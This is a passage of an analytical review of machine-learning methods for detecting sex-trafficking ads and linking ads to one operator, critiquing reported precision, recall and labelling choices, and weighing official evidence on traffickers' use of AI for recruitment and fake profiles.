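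The classifier combined BERT with word vectors and a method that sorts words into topics. With precision set at 85 per cent, it found 69 per cent of the trafficking ads. Each method alone found 28 to 42 per cent.

These scores come from a test set in which about half the ads were positive. At that precision and recall, the classifier would wrongly flag about 12 per cent of the other ads. If 5 per cent of a site's ads involved trafficking, the upper limit the researchers assumed, precision would fall to about 23 per cent. Shahrokh Esfahani and colleagues acknowledge that trafficking ads are much rarer in practice, and that some of their random ads may have been for trafficking victims, so some apparent false positives may have been correct.

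The trafficking ads contained 9,662 distinct words, compared with 24,000 in the others, so the trafficking ads may have included many near-copies from the same posters. The researchers describe an ordinary 80/20 split between training and test ads and mention no step to keep each poster's ads in the same set. The software may therefore have achieved some of the 69 per cent by recognising particular posters, which would not help it detect a trafficker whose ads it had never processed.

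### Labels from rules

For a master's project supervised by Pablo Rivas at Baylor University, Rodriguez Perez labelled ads without asking an expert about each one. He grouped ads that shared a picture, phone number, email address or social media account. He then labelled every ad in a group as a trafficking risk if the group covered places more than 300 miles apart or contained several different contact details. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning* (2026) gives some support for grouping, as it argues that indicators can be studied effectively only in sets of ads linked to one account.

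His best classifier had a precision of 55 per cent and a recall of 37 per cent on new groups of ads, for an F1 of 44. The same kind of software scored 92 on a different task, deciding whether two ads were linked.

Neither score measures trafficking detection. An independent worker who toured distant cities or changed her phone number could count as a trafficking risk under these rules, and Lugo-Graulich's results on travel wording are evidence against the distance rule. The distance rule and the contact rule mostly picked out different groups, which Rodriguez Perez says could mean that both are poor predictors. He had also replaced phone numbers in the text with a placeholder, and the positive test ads had more than twice as many placeholders on average, so the classifier may have been partly relying on the number of placeholders.

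### Language models in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has used far more ads. In *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025), Freeman, Nguyen and colleagues trained new versions of BERT from scratch on 19.8 million distinct texts from 240 million ads collected between June 2020 and February 2025. They tested whether the models could identify if two texts came from the same source, and deliberately did not try to predict trafficking.

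General-purpose models for comparing sentences did worse on this task than TF-IDF, the word-counting method. The models trained on ads did best, especially on recall. The researchers blame the differences between ordinary text and sex ads, which contain many emoji, grammatical errors and deliberate disguises. General language models can therefore handle these ads poorly unless developers adapt them. However, the experiment tested only models that analyse text, all much smaller than current chatbots, which might do better.

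*The Traffickers' Pitch* (2026) applies language models to 85,841 job ads to look for deceptive recruitment, and reports that the models behave in systematically different ways on safe ads and ads associated with trafficking. But deceptive job ads are aimed at potential victims, while sex ads are aimed at buyers, so a method that works on one may fail on the other. Neither of these studies measures how well a chatbot-style model can identify trafficking in sex ads.

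### Coded language and ageing classifiers

Coded language keeps changing, which is a problem for any classifier trained on old ads. Suppose a term appeared in 40 per cent of the trafficking ads used for training and 5 per cent of the others. The classifier would give ads with the term a higher trafficking score and ads without it a somewhat lower one. If a site then blocks the term and everyone stops using it, trafficking ads will get lower scores even if nothing else about them has changed.

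Developers need newly labelled ads to retrain the classifier. Experts can supply opinions to use as labels fairly quickly, but labels based on criminal cases depend on cases that may take years to close. By itself, a new term is weak evidence of trafficking, because independent workers also change their wording to avoid prosecution.

Word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, can help software recognise substitutions. If a new spelling appears in the same surroundings as the old word, the two will have similar vectors. Tong and colleagues trained vectors on a million unlabelled ads, which covered 95 per cent of the distinct words in Trafficking-10k, compared with 50 per cent for vectors trained on Wikipedia. *Sex Trafficking Detection with Ordinal Regression Neural Networks* used similarity between vectors to find additions to a list of warning terms.

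Recovering hidden terms works when advertisers disguise a word but keep its meaning. It works less well if traffickers stop using suspicious language and write like independent workers, because their ads then contain no hidden terms.

A trafficking classifier seems very likely to lose accuracy over time, but none of these experiments measured how quickly. To do that, researchers would need to train it on one year's ads and test it on ads from each later year, using equally reliable labels throughout. Freeman and colleagues had almost five years of ads and could have tried this for their matching task, but they combined the years. They say only that their models need to be monitored and adapted as language changes.

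The ads in Trafficking-10k came from Backpage, according to Rodriguez Perez, so the site may have edited them before the experts gave their opinions.

### Emoji and disguised phone numbers

Emoji can replace words that a filter would catch. Jessica Whitney and colleagues studied them in a sample of sex ads in 2018. According to Shahrokh Esfahani and colleagues, the team based the emoji's meanings on interviews with police and anti-trafficking workers, and proposed tracking the emoji as possible indicators of trafficking. The meanings are therefore expert opinion. According to Rodriguez Perez, the study also treated selling sexual services as a sign of trafficking in itself, which would make almost every commercial sex ad suspicious.

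Shahrokh Esfahani and colleagues tested whether emoji mattered to their classifier. Recall was 69 per cent with the original text and 67 per cent after they removed punctuation and emoji. With a different version of BERT, the same removal raised recall from 65 to 69 per cent. This suggests that emoji added little, but the software had converted them into words, so much of their meaning probably remained.

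Freeman and colleagues found that many emoji with reported links to drugs or commercial sex had similar vectors. This means that advertisers use the symbols in similar contexts, but it doesn't confirm what each one means or whether anyone is being trafficked, so the researchers' claim that it validates the reports is too strong. The method is more useful for finding unfamiliar symbols for people to examine, and the researchers found several that were not on their original list.

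Phone numbers are easier to study because a disguised number has one correct reading. *Character-Based Models for Adversarial Phone Number Extraction* (Chambers, Forman and colleagues, 2019) began with 250,000 ads from Backpage and Craigslist. An existing extraction program had a reported accuracy of 99 per cent, but 72 per cent of the ads were a single line with an undisguised number. The overall score was therefore a poor measure of how well the program handled the difficult ads.

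The team looked for ads in which the program had failed to find any number. Student volunteers identified about 200 real examples of disguised numbers, and students invented about 200 more to defeat the program. These were too few for training, so the researchers generated 100,000 artificial examples for that purpose and kept the original 400 or so for development and testing.

Chambers and colleagues' best-known model treats each character as a small picture. During training, the software slightly distorts the pictures so that the model learns general shapes and can recognise symbols it has never seen. They report that this improved number recognition by 89 per cent over a version without pictures. That figure is a relative improvement, not the share of numbers the model read correctly.

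The software's task was also easier in the experiment than it would be on a website, because it mostly worked on short extracts that contained only the disguised number. On a website, it would first have to find the number in the ad. *Extracting Phone Numbers from Adversarial & Visually Corrupted Text* extended the work to full ads.

Chambers and colleagues point out that advertisers can disguise a phone number only so far, because buyers who cannot work it out will not call. The same limit applies to coded words. Advertisers can keep inventing new ones, but buyers have to learn them, and software and investigators can learn from the same ads.

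### Fluent generated ads

When a language model corrects spelling or replaces stock phrases, it may remove features these classifiers use, even if it adds no coded language. If a classifier learned that certain errors were common in trafficking ads, it would probably give a corrected ad a lower score. But if its training data included very few polished ads, it could also score them too high because the style is unfamiliar.

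Retraining could teach the classifier to flag AI writing itself if most of the AI-generated ads in the new training set came from trafficking cases. It would then flag independent workers who had used a chatbot to improve their English.

Software that takes account of context might still detect things a word list misses. For example, a generated ad could contain an unusual phrase meaning that another person handles all the bookings. A list would miss this unless it included that exact phrase, but a language model might identify the meaning. The model could not detect the arrangement if the advertiser left it out of the ad.

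Experiments on real ads give some support for the value of context. On Trafficking-10k, the neural network matched the experts' opinions better than the police keywords did, and the phone-number experiment included real disguised numbers. None of the studies described here tested a trafficking classifier on generated ads, so the effect of fluent AI writing is still a prediction.

Researchers could test how AI rewording affects a trafficking classifier by having a language model reword ads from closed cases, some involving trafficking and some not. They could then compare the classifier's precision and recall on the original and reworded versions. If they reworded only the trafficking ads, a classifier could get a high score just by recognising AI writing.

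## Experiments that link ads to one operator

One ad is poor evidence of who controls the person in it. If investigators can show that the same operator placed ads for six women in four cities, they have good reason to ask who is moving the women and who takes the money. Linking ads also helps investigators work out how many people are involved. Freeman, Bott and colleagues (2025) point out in *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* that 100 ads in one place could come from 100 people, one person posting 100 times, or anything in between.

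Some researchers treat the links themselves as a sign of trafficking. *INFOSHIELD* (Lee, Vajiac and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that 56 per cent of victims have no input into their ads and that the average pimp has four to six victims. It concludes that one person writes most suspected ads, for several victims at a time. Both *INFOSHIELD* and its follow-up, *DeltaShield* (2023), claim that small clusters of near-identical ads usually signal trafficking. This claim is too strong, because an agency's ads would also form a cluster, as would an independent worker's weekly reposts of the same text.

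There are several ways to link ads, and each can go wrong:

| Link | What is compared | Common causes of a false link |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | The digits in each ad | Friends share a phone, a phone company reissues an old number, or software misreads a disguised one |
| Near-duplicate text | The same words in the same order | One advertiser copies another, or both use stock phrases |
| Writing habits | Spelling, punctuation, emoji and phrasing | Two people happen to write alike |
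| Reused photograph | Numerical fingerprints of the pictures | Someone steals a picture, or many people use the same logo |
| Payment | The card or account that paid for the ads | An agency or a friend pays for several independent workers |
| Timing and place | Posting dates and target cities | Independent workers tour the same cities |

Payment can be a very strong link between ads. In one British case, site records tied a handler to more than 20 ads. But the public can't see who paid for an ad, and the experiments described here relied on what advertisers had posted. Dates and places are easier to collect but are weak links on their own. They are more useful for tracing where a group of ads has moved once something else has connected them.

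### Near-duplicate text

InfoShield, the software built by Lee and colleagues, first looks for phrases of up to five words that are rare in the collection, and puts ads that share one into a rough group. It then lines up the texts in each group and looks for a template, which is fixed wording with gaps where the ads differ. For example, three product notices that differ only in the item and the price would fit one template with two gaps.

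The software decides whether to keep a template by working out how much space it would save:

total cost = cost of storing the templates + cost of storing each ad's differences from its template

Suppose five ads have 20 words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Storing one word takes about 13 bits, so storing the ads separately takes about 1,330 bits. If the ads differ in only two words, the software can store the shared wording once and then two words for each ad. This takes about 570 bits, including some bookkeeping, so the software keeps the template and links the ads. If a language model had reworded each ad, few words would line up, a template would save little or nothing, and the software would probably treat the ads as unrelated.

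To test InfoShield, Lee and colleagues counted every ad that fitted a template as suspicious. On Trafficking-10k, the collection labelled by experts, precision was 84.8 per cent and recall was 50.7 per cent. The earlier neural network that used text and photographs had lower precision but higher recall. This comparison is uncertain because exact duplicates make up 12 per cent of the collection, and the experts had given conflicting labels to 40 per cent of them.

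A second collection, from Marinus Analytics, had 157,258 ads, including ads from 96 massage parlours and six clusters of spam. InfoShield found nearly all the suspicious ads, with recall of 99.8 per cent and precision of 85.4 per cent, but it often grouped them differently from the experts. Its groupings scored only 43.1 for agreement with theirs, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. This score is more relevant to an investigator who wants to know which ads have the same operator. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since a parlour that used three templates would appear as three clusters.

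Press coverage made the tool sound more reliable than this. Route Fifty's *Algorithm Analyzes Escort Ads to Detect Human Trafficking* (2022) put the precision at 85 per cent and said the researchers did not report any false positives. At that precision, about 15 of every 100 flagged ads are false positives, judged by the experts' labels. Lee and colleagues take such errors seriously because police had stopped using earlier tools that produced too many.

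### Writing habits

Near-duplicate matching can fail to link two ads by the same person if their wording differs. Authorship attribution tries to link them through writing habits that carry over from one text to another. The largest experiment of this kind on sex ads, *IDTraffickers* (2023), started with 513,705 Backpage ads from 41 American cities, posted between December 2015 and April 2016.

Nobody had recorded who wrote these ads, so the researchers used phone numbers as a substitute. They gave ads the same "vendor" label if they shared a number or were connected through a chain of shared numbers. Only 202,439 ads had a number, which is 39 per cent, although the paper gives 37. Dropping vendors with fewer than five ads left 87,595 ads from 5,244 vendors. The researchers masked the phone numbers to protect people's privacy, which also prevented the software from matching ads by number.

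In the first test, the software had to choose which of the 5,244 vendors had posted an ad. It scored 0.87 on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each vendor, so a vendor with five ads counts as much as one with 500. In the second test, the software took one ad and ranked the others by their similarity to it. If the vendor had 20 other ads in the collection, for example, the researchers checked the top 20 results. On average, about 88 per cent of the checked results were from the right vendor, compared with 16 per cent before the software was trained on these ads. The software did worse on vendors with few ads.

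These high scores probably overstate how well the method would work in an investigation. The software had already been trained on ads by the vendors it was searching for. The researchers also could not reliably mask working names and locations, so some matches may depend more on a name or neighbourhood than on writing style. Every ad in the test had a phone number, but the method is most needed for ads without one.

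The phone labels can also be wrong. In one error, the software confused two vendors who both used long runs of question marks and mentioned Japanese services. The researchers suspect that some vendors with different labels are the same operator, which would make the software's match correct. But the two vendors may just write alike. Runs of question marks can also appear when a computer fails to store emoji, so they could come from the way someone copied the ads.

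### Adding photographs

Most ads have pictures, and an operator who varies the text may reuse a room, a pose or a style of lighting. In *MATCHED*, Saxena, Bashpole and colleagues (2024) tested whether software could use both text and pictures to link ads to one operator. They took 28,513 Backpage ads from seven cities, with 55,115 different pictures, and used phone numbers to group the ads into 3,549 vendors. They trained the software on ads from the South and also tested it on ads from three other regions.

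In identifying the vendor of a southern ad, the software scored 0.65 using text, 0.64 using pictures, and 0.98 using both. That jump is suspiciously large. Saxena and colleagues paired each text with each of its pictures, so an ad with five pictures became five examples. If some of these were used for training and others for testing, the software could have matched a text it had already processed. The researchers acknowledge that the pairing may partly explain the result.

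The benefit was much smaller in the search test. Training on both kinds of material improved text searches by 5.43 per cent and picture searches by only 0.75 per cent, and the researchers still describe picture searches as unreliable. They report that the software did equally well on vendors who appeared only in the new regions. That is encouraging, but near-duplicate ads remained in the collection, and software can find those without analysing style.

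The text score of 0.65 is well below the 0.87 in *IDTraffickers*. The two collections differ, but one likely reason is that MATCHED has about eight ads per vendor, while *IDTraffickers* has about 17. Authorship attribution may therefore be least reliable for new or small operators.

Both collections cover only five months, which is too short to show how operators change their writing over time. *Connecting online criminal behavior with machine learning*, the doctoral thesis that includes both projects, lists changing criminal behaviour among the method's limitations and calls for newer ads from more sites and countries. Saxena and colleagues advise police to use the results to guide investigations, not as direct evidence in a prosecution.

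### Linking across nine sites

Since Backpage closed, an operator's ads may be on several sites. The University of Alabama group whose language models were described earlier has built a system that combines the text, contact details and picture fingerprints of ads from different sites. Freeman and colleagues tested it on 10.3 million ads that appeared on nine sites between May and August 2022.

The system treats each distinct text, phone number and picture as a point, and draws a line between points that appear in the same ad. It then puts everything connected by a chain of lines into one group. If ad A has the same phone number as ad B, and ad B has the same picture as ad C, all three go into one group even if A and C share no text, phone number or picture. The system can therefore follow an operator who changes one detail at a time.

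Shared pictures and phrases can also link unrelated advertisers. Thousands of them may use the OnlyFans logo or a bland phrase about being available, and some steal each other's pictures. When the researchers combined the data from all nine sites, one group contained 57 per cent of the texts, pictures and contact details. No operator is that large, so the group was useless to an investigator.

To break up the giant group, the researchers trained a classifier to estimate whether the same poster had written two ad headings. They had no verified examples, so they assumed that the smaller groups were correct and labelled two headings as having the same author if they came from the same small group, and different authors if they didn't. The system then cut the connection between any two headings in the giant group whose estimated chance of sharing an author was below 70 per cent.

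The filter reduced the giant group from 57 per cent of the data to 18 per cent, though the group still contained about 1.4 million texts, pictures and contact details. The total number of groups rose from 143,489 to 291,530. Freeman and colleagues treat the extra groups as a gain for investigators, and many of them may be, but cutting true links also produces more groups, so the count does not measure accuracy.

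The evidence from practice is more persuasive. The group gives police and charities lists of people or operators advertising in their area, with recent contact details, so that they can contact them without searching the sites themselves. Freeman and colleagues say this work has helped identify more than 60 potential trafficking victims. They say "potential" because a conviction usually requires a victim's testimony, which is often hard to obtain. Based on their fieldwork, they also say that nobody can tell from the ads alone whether a person is being trafficked.

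The data still contains scams. To filter them out, the group often excludes operators who advertise only occasionally in a partner's area, because in its experience scammers target many places at once. This probably removes a lot of noise, but it could also remove a trafficker who moves victims quickly from city to city.

### From job offers to sex ads

Cosmos' *AI maps the hidden supply chains of sex trafficking* describes a system from Hamsa Bastani and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. The system searches millions of posts for cases in which the same entity offers an innocent-sounding job, such as modelling or massage, in one place and advertises sex in another. The researchers found that recruitment often took place in suburban and rural areas, far from where the sex was sold.

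A link between a modelling offer and a sex ad with the same phone number could be more informative than most, because it suggests how someone might have been deceived, and deception is one of the means in the Palermo definition. Two sex ads that share a number don't show how either person came to be advertised. The link doesn't prove deception, since an agency may explain the work honestly when an applicant calls, or the number may have changed hands between the two posts. Cosmos gives no error rate for the links, so the recruitment map is best treated as a guide to where police and social services might look.

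### What happens if a model rewrites each ad

Near-duplicate matching is the most vulnerable to AI rewriting, but authorship attribution is vulnerable too. In *IDTraffickers*, punctuation, emoji, spaces and random characters made up about 47 per cent of the text, compared with 11 to 12 per cent in two ordinary collections. A language model asked for a polished ad would probably tidy up much of this. The software could still compare names, prices and locations, which would mostly remain, but the text would show less of the writer's personal style.

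Saxena and colleagues warn that advertisers could use language models to vary their style and image models to hide visual habits, but they did not test this. The *IDTraffickers*, MATCHED and nine-site ads all predate ChatGPT's release. Researchers have tried disguising authorship in other kinds of writing, but none of the experiments described here used ads that a model had reworded. The phone-labelled collections would suit such a test, because rewording the text would not change the labels.

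Linking ads by phone number doesn't depend on how the ads are worded. A buyer still has to reach the seller, so the ad needs a number, an account name or a message button. How useful these are for linking ads varies by site. On one of the nine sites, Freeman and colleagues found 257,250 different phone numbers in 257,252 ads, so matching numbers would link almost none of that site's ads. If buyers use a message button, the public ad may have no contact details, and an investigator needs the site's account records.

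Reused photographs can also link ads after the wording changes, unless the pictures are replaced too, and rewording does not affect payment records. But rewriting can make these links less reliable if a system uses text to check them. The filter in the nine-site study could remove a genuine connection between ads that shared a phone number because their headings looked different. It could also keep a false connection between unrelated advertisers who used the same chatbot because their headings looked alike. A system built for AI-written ads should probably give a shared number more weight than a difference in style.

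A simple calculation shows why it helps to have several kinds of link. The figures are invented. Suppose that, among pairs of ads that really have the same operator, text matching catches 80 per cent, phone matching 60 per cent and image matching 50 per cent. If the methods miss pairs independently of each other, the share that at least one method catches is:

1 − (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.96, or 96 per cent

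Now suppose AI rewriting reduces text matching to 20 per cent:

1 − (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.84, or 84 per cent

The combined system still catches most pairs, although it misses four times as many as before, 16 per cent instead of 4.

It is optimistic to assume that the methods miss pairs independently, because an operator careful enough to reword every ad is more likely to change phones and pictures too. The methods will therefore tend to miss the same pairs. In the worst case, the weaker methods catch only pairs that the best method also catches, and the combined system finds 80 per cent of pairs before rewriting and 60 per cent afterwards. The real figure after rewriting would probably be between 60 and 84 per cent, and closer to 60 for the most careful operators.

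Accepting a link from any of the three methods also combines their mistakes. A thousand ads form 499,500 pairs. If each method wrongly linked one unrelated pair in 10,000, each would produce about 50 false links, and the three together about 150. Because chains of links form the groups, a single false link could attach an independent worker's ads to a trafficker's. An investigator should therefore check which detail connects two ads before treating their advertisers as associates.

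## Evidence that traffickers use AI to write ads

Rewording every ad with a language model would make an operator's ads harder to link, but it is unclear how many traffickers do this. Most of the public evidence on traffickers' use of AI concerns how they recruit victims rather than how they sell them to buyers. The closest thing to a documented case is the AI-generated fake profiles that investigators reported after a European police operation in May 2026.

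Levesque's *Synthetic Proximity*, an article on trafficking law, describes AI-generated advertisements as already part of trafficking. These are job ads aimed at victims, which are easy to confuse with sex ads aimed at buyers. They lure workers into scam centres, compounds where criminals force people to defraud strangers online. The ads are evidence that some traffickers use AI, but not that anyone uses it to write sex ads.

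Some claims about AI and trafficking rest on documented cases, in which someone can link a particular text or profile to an AI model. Others rest on official assessments, which give an agency's view of what criminals are doing, often without presenting the underlying cases. Still others are forecasts based on what the technology can do.

### Fake profiles on subscription sites

INTERPOL's *Police ‘hackathon’ identifies sexual exploitation networks on content subscription sites* (2026) describes Operation CyberProtect III, which INTERPOL ran with the OSCE from 19 to 22 May 2026. Officers looked at sites where subscribers pay for a performer's pictures, videos or live streams. According to Group-IB, a cybersecurity company that supported the operation, 14 officers from seven countries identified 34 suspicious cases, 18 suspect profiles and 27 potential victims. Police Professional's headline,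 *'Hackathon' uncovers 27 trafficking victims on subscription content sites*, omits the word "potential", but a four-day search for leads could hardly have established that all 27 were trafficking victims.

Police Professional's list of findings includes AI-generated fake profiles that criminals used alongside accounts run by people. Euro Security's *INTERPOL and Group-IB uncover digital exploitation networks* (2026) adds that groups increasingly rely on such profiles to expand their reach. It gives no figures for 2026 or any earlier year, so readers cannot verify the increase from the article.

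A profile on one of these sites is similar to a commercial sex ad, since it presents a person to people who may pay for sexual content. The finding is therefore relevant, but Euro Security does not explain whether AI generated the profiles' text, their pictures, or both. It is also unclear whether the profiles stood for real victims. A fake profile could advertise a woman who doesn't exist, with someone else answering the messages. It would be an AI-generated ad for a trafficked person only if it sent subscribers to a victim's real account.

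The operation's other findings describe control that does not depend on AI. Recruiters promised women an income or modelling work, then took over their accounts, kept most of the earnings and pressed them to make more explicit material. In one messaging group, investigators found up to 28,000 posts in which people traded and brokered content producers. Police Professional also mentions coaching programmes that teach men to profit from exploiting women on subscription sites. If police obtained the course materials, they could check them for advice to use chatbots, which would be better evidence of common practice than a few suspicious profiles.

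### Where a documented case could come from

Proof of AI use is more likely to be on a suspect's phone or computer than in the finished ad. INTERPOL's *Global human trafficking operation detects 1,194 potential victims, arrests 158 suspects* describes a Ukrainian inquiry into a scheme that took women to Berlin for sexual exploitation. Police arrested a woman after they searched her devices and found profiles advertising sexual services in Germany. A similar search could show how a suspect wrote a profile if the device still held a chatbot conversation containing a draft.

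The company that runs a chatbot may also have a record of the request. But OSCE points out that anyone can download some capable models for free and run them on a good laptop, where no company sees the request. AI companies' reports of misuse will therefore be incomplete, even if the companies monitor their own services well. In 2024, OSCE recommended that technology companies report suspected misuse for trafficking to the authorities, and that anti-trafficking organisations document suspected use of generative AI in their cases.

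Prosecutors have little reason to collect evidence that a trafficker used AI to write ads. To convict someone of trafficking an adult, they have to prove what the defendant did to the victim and why, and it rarely matters whether the defendant typed the ad. Levesque argues that prosecutors may be unable to prove deception if they cannot prove that a trafficker used AI. This seems too strong, because if a man promises a woman modelling work and then sells her for sex, the promise was false whether he or a chatbot wrote it. Levesque is more convincing in saying that many prosecution offices lack the forensic skills to show that AI wrote a text.

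Some of the cases in *Synthetic Proximity* also need checking before anyone relies on them. The main trafficking example is a 2022 investigation by French and Spanish police with INTERPOL, which Levesque cites from secondary literature as a demonstration of AI-enabled recruitment in several languages. Chatbots were not yet in wide use, so the recruiters are unlikely to have used one like today's. Levesque also cites a report by Anthropic, an AI company, that bad actors had AI perform 80 to 90 per cent of their operational tasks, and describes North Koreans who used fabricated identities to get technology jobs, but presents neither as a trafficking case. These cases are evidence of what organised groups can do with AI, but a man who controls three women from a rented flat may have neither the skills nor the need to do the same.

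### What official reports say

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published its *Global Report on Trafficking in Persons 2026* on 30 November. The press release, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026), says that technology, including AI, is transforming how traffickers exploit and profit from victims. The report draws on official statistics from 152 countries and more than 1,200 court case narratives.

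The summaries are vague about AI, however. *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026), a UN News story in Global Issues, names social media, dating apps, gaming environments and encrypted messaging, all of which traffickers could use before chatbots. *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026), an AFP story in The Straits Times, is more specific. It says that criminal networks increasingly use AI and deepfakes (realistic fake pictures, video or audio) to recruit and manipulate victims. i24NEWS's *تقرير أممي*, an Arabic summary of the same report, makes the weaker claim that some networks have begun to do this. HeadTopics' *Informe ONU Trata Personas 2026* mentions blackmail with real or AI-generated intimate material. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and not a strong source, and blackmail would in any case be a way to control a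 victim rather than advertise her.

The UNODC figure that news reports quote most is a 78 per cent rise between 2019 and 2024 in the rate at which authorities detected girls trafficked for sexual exploitation. It would be easy to connect this with AI, but the dates are against it. The rate rose by about 12 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The earlier rise, from 2019 to 2022, must therefore have been:

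1.78 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.59, or about 59 per cent

About three-quarters of the increase had happened by 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. Better detection may also explain part of the later 12 per cent rise. Convictions for trafficking rose by 24 per cent over the same two years, which UNODC takes as a sign that national authorities have become better at finding and prosecuting cases.

American officials have made similar claims about recruitment. In its 2025 trafficking report, quoted in Telegraph India's *US report flags AI weaponisation in human trafficking; India in Tier 2*, the State Department says that criminals use AI translation to write culturally nuanced messages to victims in the victims' own languages. It also warns that traffickers may use AI to mask victims' identities as well as their own. The quoted examples are of traffickers posing as children, or as a victim's friends and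 family, to gain trust or control, though masking a victim's identity could also cover a false profile aimed at buyers.

UNODC and the European Union issued a joint warning in July 2026 about trafficking into scam centres. CDE Almería's *UNODC and the EU warn of rising human trafficking for criminal activities* (2026) reports that the criminals recruit through deceptive job ads and use AI-facilitated technologies to expand their operations. This evidence again concerns recruitment, and it involves a form of exploitation other than commercial sex.

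Several official bodies agree that traffickers use AI to recruit. Their agreement makes the claim more credible, but less so than if each had reached it independently. These organisations read each other's work, and one may repeat another's warning as background in its own report.

### The OSCE forecast

The most direct official statement about sex ads is still a November 2024 brief by the OSCE and the Bali Process, which found very little research on the subject. The two organizations expect traffickers to use generative AI mainly for deceptive and coercive recruitment on digital platforms. They also say that AI-generated personas and content will enhance ads for commercial sexual exploitation, which could make traffickers' ads harder to tell from those of consenting adults.

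OSCE argues that traffickers adopt technology to cut costs, earn more or avoid detection, and that they used websites, social media and new payment systems for those purposes soon after each appeared. Criminals in related fields, such as fraud, already use generative AI. OSCE therefore expects traffickers to use it too, mostly through ordinary consumer products rather than specially built software. This reasoning is a sensible way to prepare for a risk, but it does not measure the size of that risk. The charts in OSCE's brief showing how cheap and easy each technique will become are labelled "not to scale", and the foreword describes the document as a foundation for further discussion.

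The OSCE is more cautious when it describes the present. It says that people already copy and paste AI translations to deceive others. Even in scam centres, where there is more evidence of AI use, it says that only some scammers used AI, and only in some contexts.

Two years later, the official assessments broadly support the prediction about recruitment. The fake profiles from CyberProtect III give some support to the prediction about personas. The claim that ads will become harder to tell apart remains untested. It assumes that the wording of ads once separated the two groups reasonably well, but Lugo-Graulich's comparison with closed cases suggests that it often didn't.

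### Evidence from job ads

Recruitment ads are easier to study than private messages because many are public. In *The Trafficker's Pitch*, the study of 85,841 job ads mentioned earlier, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for deceptive offers on small job boards. They started with 96 ads on Craigslist and found 11 other sites with the same ads or phone numbers. Ten were Chinese- and Russian-language boards for jobs in the United States, and one was an escort site. They then searched Google for the phone numbers in the job ads and labelled an ad risky if its number also appeared on an escort site, and safe if it didn't.

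To check the labels, people read 420 of the ads and looked for supposed signs of trafficking, such as vague duties or very high pay. They found at least one sign in 239 of the 250 ads labeled risky and in 9 of the 170 labeled safe. The labels therefore reflect a real difference in the ads, but they don't confirm trafficking. Nobody investigated the employers, and a business that sells sex with its workers' agreement might advertise in the same places.

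The researchers removed the phone numbers and trained several classifiers on the remaining text. A vote among the classifiers did very well, although the paper reports its scores inconsistently. For risky ads, the body of the paper gives 99 per cent precision and 94 per cent recall, while the results table gives 96 and 99 per cent.

Part of that success may come simply from recognising massage jobs. Of about 11,000 ads that the study counted as risky, 9,558, or roughly 87 per cent, were for massage work, so software could score well without learning much about how a deceptive offer differs from an honest one. A test on massage ads alone would better measure whether it can tell the two apart. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes may fall disproportionately on stigmatised industries such as massage and modelling.

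General language models did worse at the same task. When the researchers gave them prompts based on the UN's descriptions of trafficking, with no examples, the models' accuracy ranged from 12 to 81 per cent. Even 81 per cent may not mean much, because four-fifths of the ads in one of the study's two samples were meant to be safe, and a model that called every ad in such a sample safe would score 80 per cent.

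The study is useful for understanding sex ads mainly because it shows that some phone numbers appear both in job offers and on escort sites. An investigator can follow such a number regardless of how either ad is worded. But the study compared risky ads with safe ones, not AI-written ads with human-written ones, so it doesn't estimate how many recruiters or people selling sex use a language model.

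### Recognising AI-written text

Sites could at least count AI-written ads if they could reliably recognise them. Detection software generally looks for statistical regularities, such as how predictable each word is from the words before it, or compares a text with labelled examples. Both methods need enough words to find a pattern, but the introduction in a sex ad may have only 50, many of them names, places and stock phrases. A detector's accuracy on student essays or news articles is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on ads.

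Many ads also have more than one author. A woman might write her own introduction and ask a chatbot to correct the grammar, or a controller might paste a generated paragraph into an old ad. A yes-or-no answer about whether AI wrote the ad would be misleading in both cases.

Moderators also seldom learn whether their guesses were right. The site staff Sanders and Keighley interviewed treated poor English and a businesslike tone as warning signs. A moderator could learn to suspect very smooth English instead, but could not tell from the ad whether the writer used a chatbot, hired a copywriter or simply wrote well.

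Uniform machine style might do little to expose traffickers, though some people hope it will. In an invented example, a site has 1,000 ads, of which 50 involve trafficking. Traffickers used a language model for 30 of their 50 ads, and other advertisers used one for 380 of their 950. The table compares a perfect detector of AI-written ads with one that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest.

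| | Trafficking ads flagged | Other ads flagged | Share of flagged ads that involve trafficking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 30 | 380 | 7.3% |
| Imperfect detector | 26 | 361 | 6.7% |

An ad chosen at random has a 5 per cent chance of involving trafficking. Even knowing for certain that AI wrote it raises that chance only to about 7 per cent. AI authorship would be a much stronger signal if traffickers used AI and independent workers rarely did. That seems unlikely, because many independent workers advertise in a second language and can use the same chatbots.

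Signs of AI writing may be more useful for linking ads than for judging a single ad. If several accounts publish ads with the same unusual structure on the same day, someone may have generated them together. An investigator would still want to find a phone number or payment that links the accounts.

### How large the effect could be

People who expect AI to have a large effect usually point to speed, languages and varied text. Speed is the weakest of these reasons for the ad itself, because traffickers have long been able to copy old ads, which is faster than using a chatbot. For example, if a trafficker controls six women and advertises each on five sites every week, he needs 30 ads. Writing them would take five hours at ten minutes each, while copying old ones would take half an hour at a minute each. A chatbot might take two minutes per ad, including typing the request and checking the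 result, or an hour in total.

Answering buyers takes more time than writing ads, so AI could save more time on replies. Levesque's best argument is that human attention used to limit how many people a recruiter could groom, and that a language model removes this limit by holding many conversations at once. The same applies to a controller who answers buyers' messages, but his income would not grow in proportion because each woman can see only so many buyers in a day.

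This physical limit matters less on subscription sites, where someone can use one fake profile to collect money from many subscribers without meeting them. That may be why generated profiles have turned up there. If so, their appearance there is weak evidence that escort ads will change in the same way.

Better translation also probably helps traffickers more with recruitment than with ads. OSCE says that generative models often translate better than familiar online services, especially for less common languages. A recruiter who can write convincingly in a village's own language can reach people who were previously hard to deceive from abroad. Sex ads are written for buyers in the destination country. In much of Europe, that means a major language such as English or German, for which cheap translation was already fairly good, so AI mostly makes the ads more polished. This could still help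 traffickers get past sites that treat clumsy English as a warning sign, though it would also spare independent migrant workers from false suspicion.

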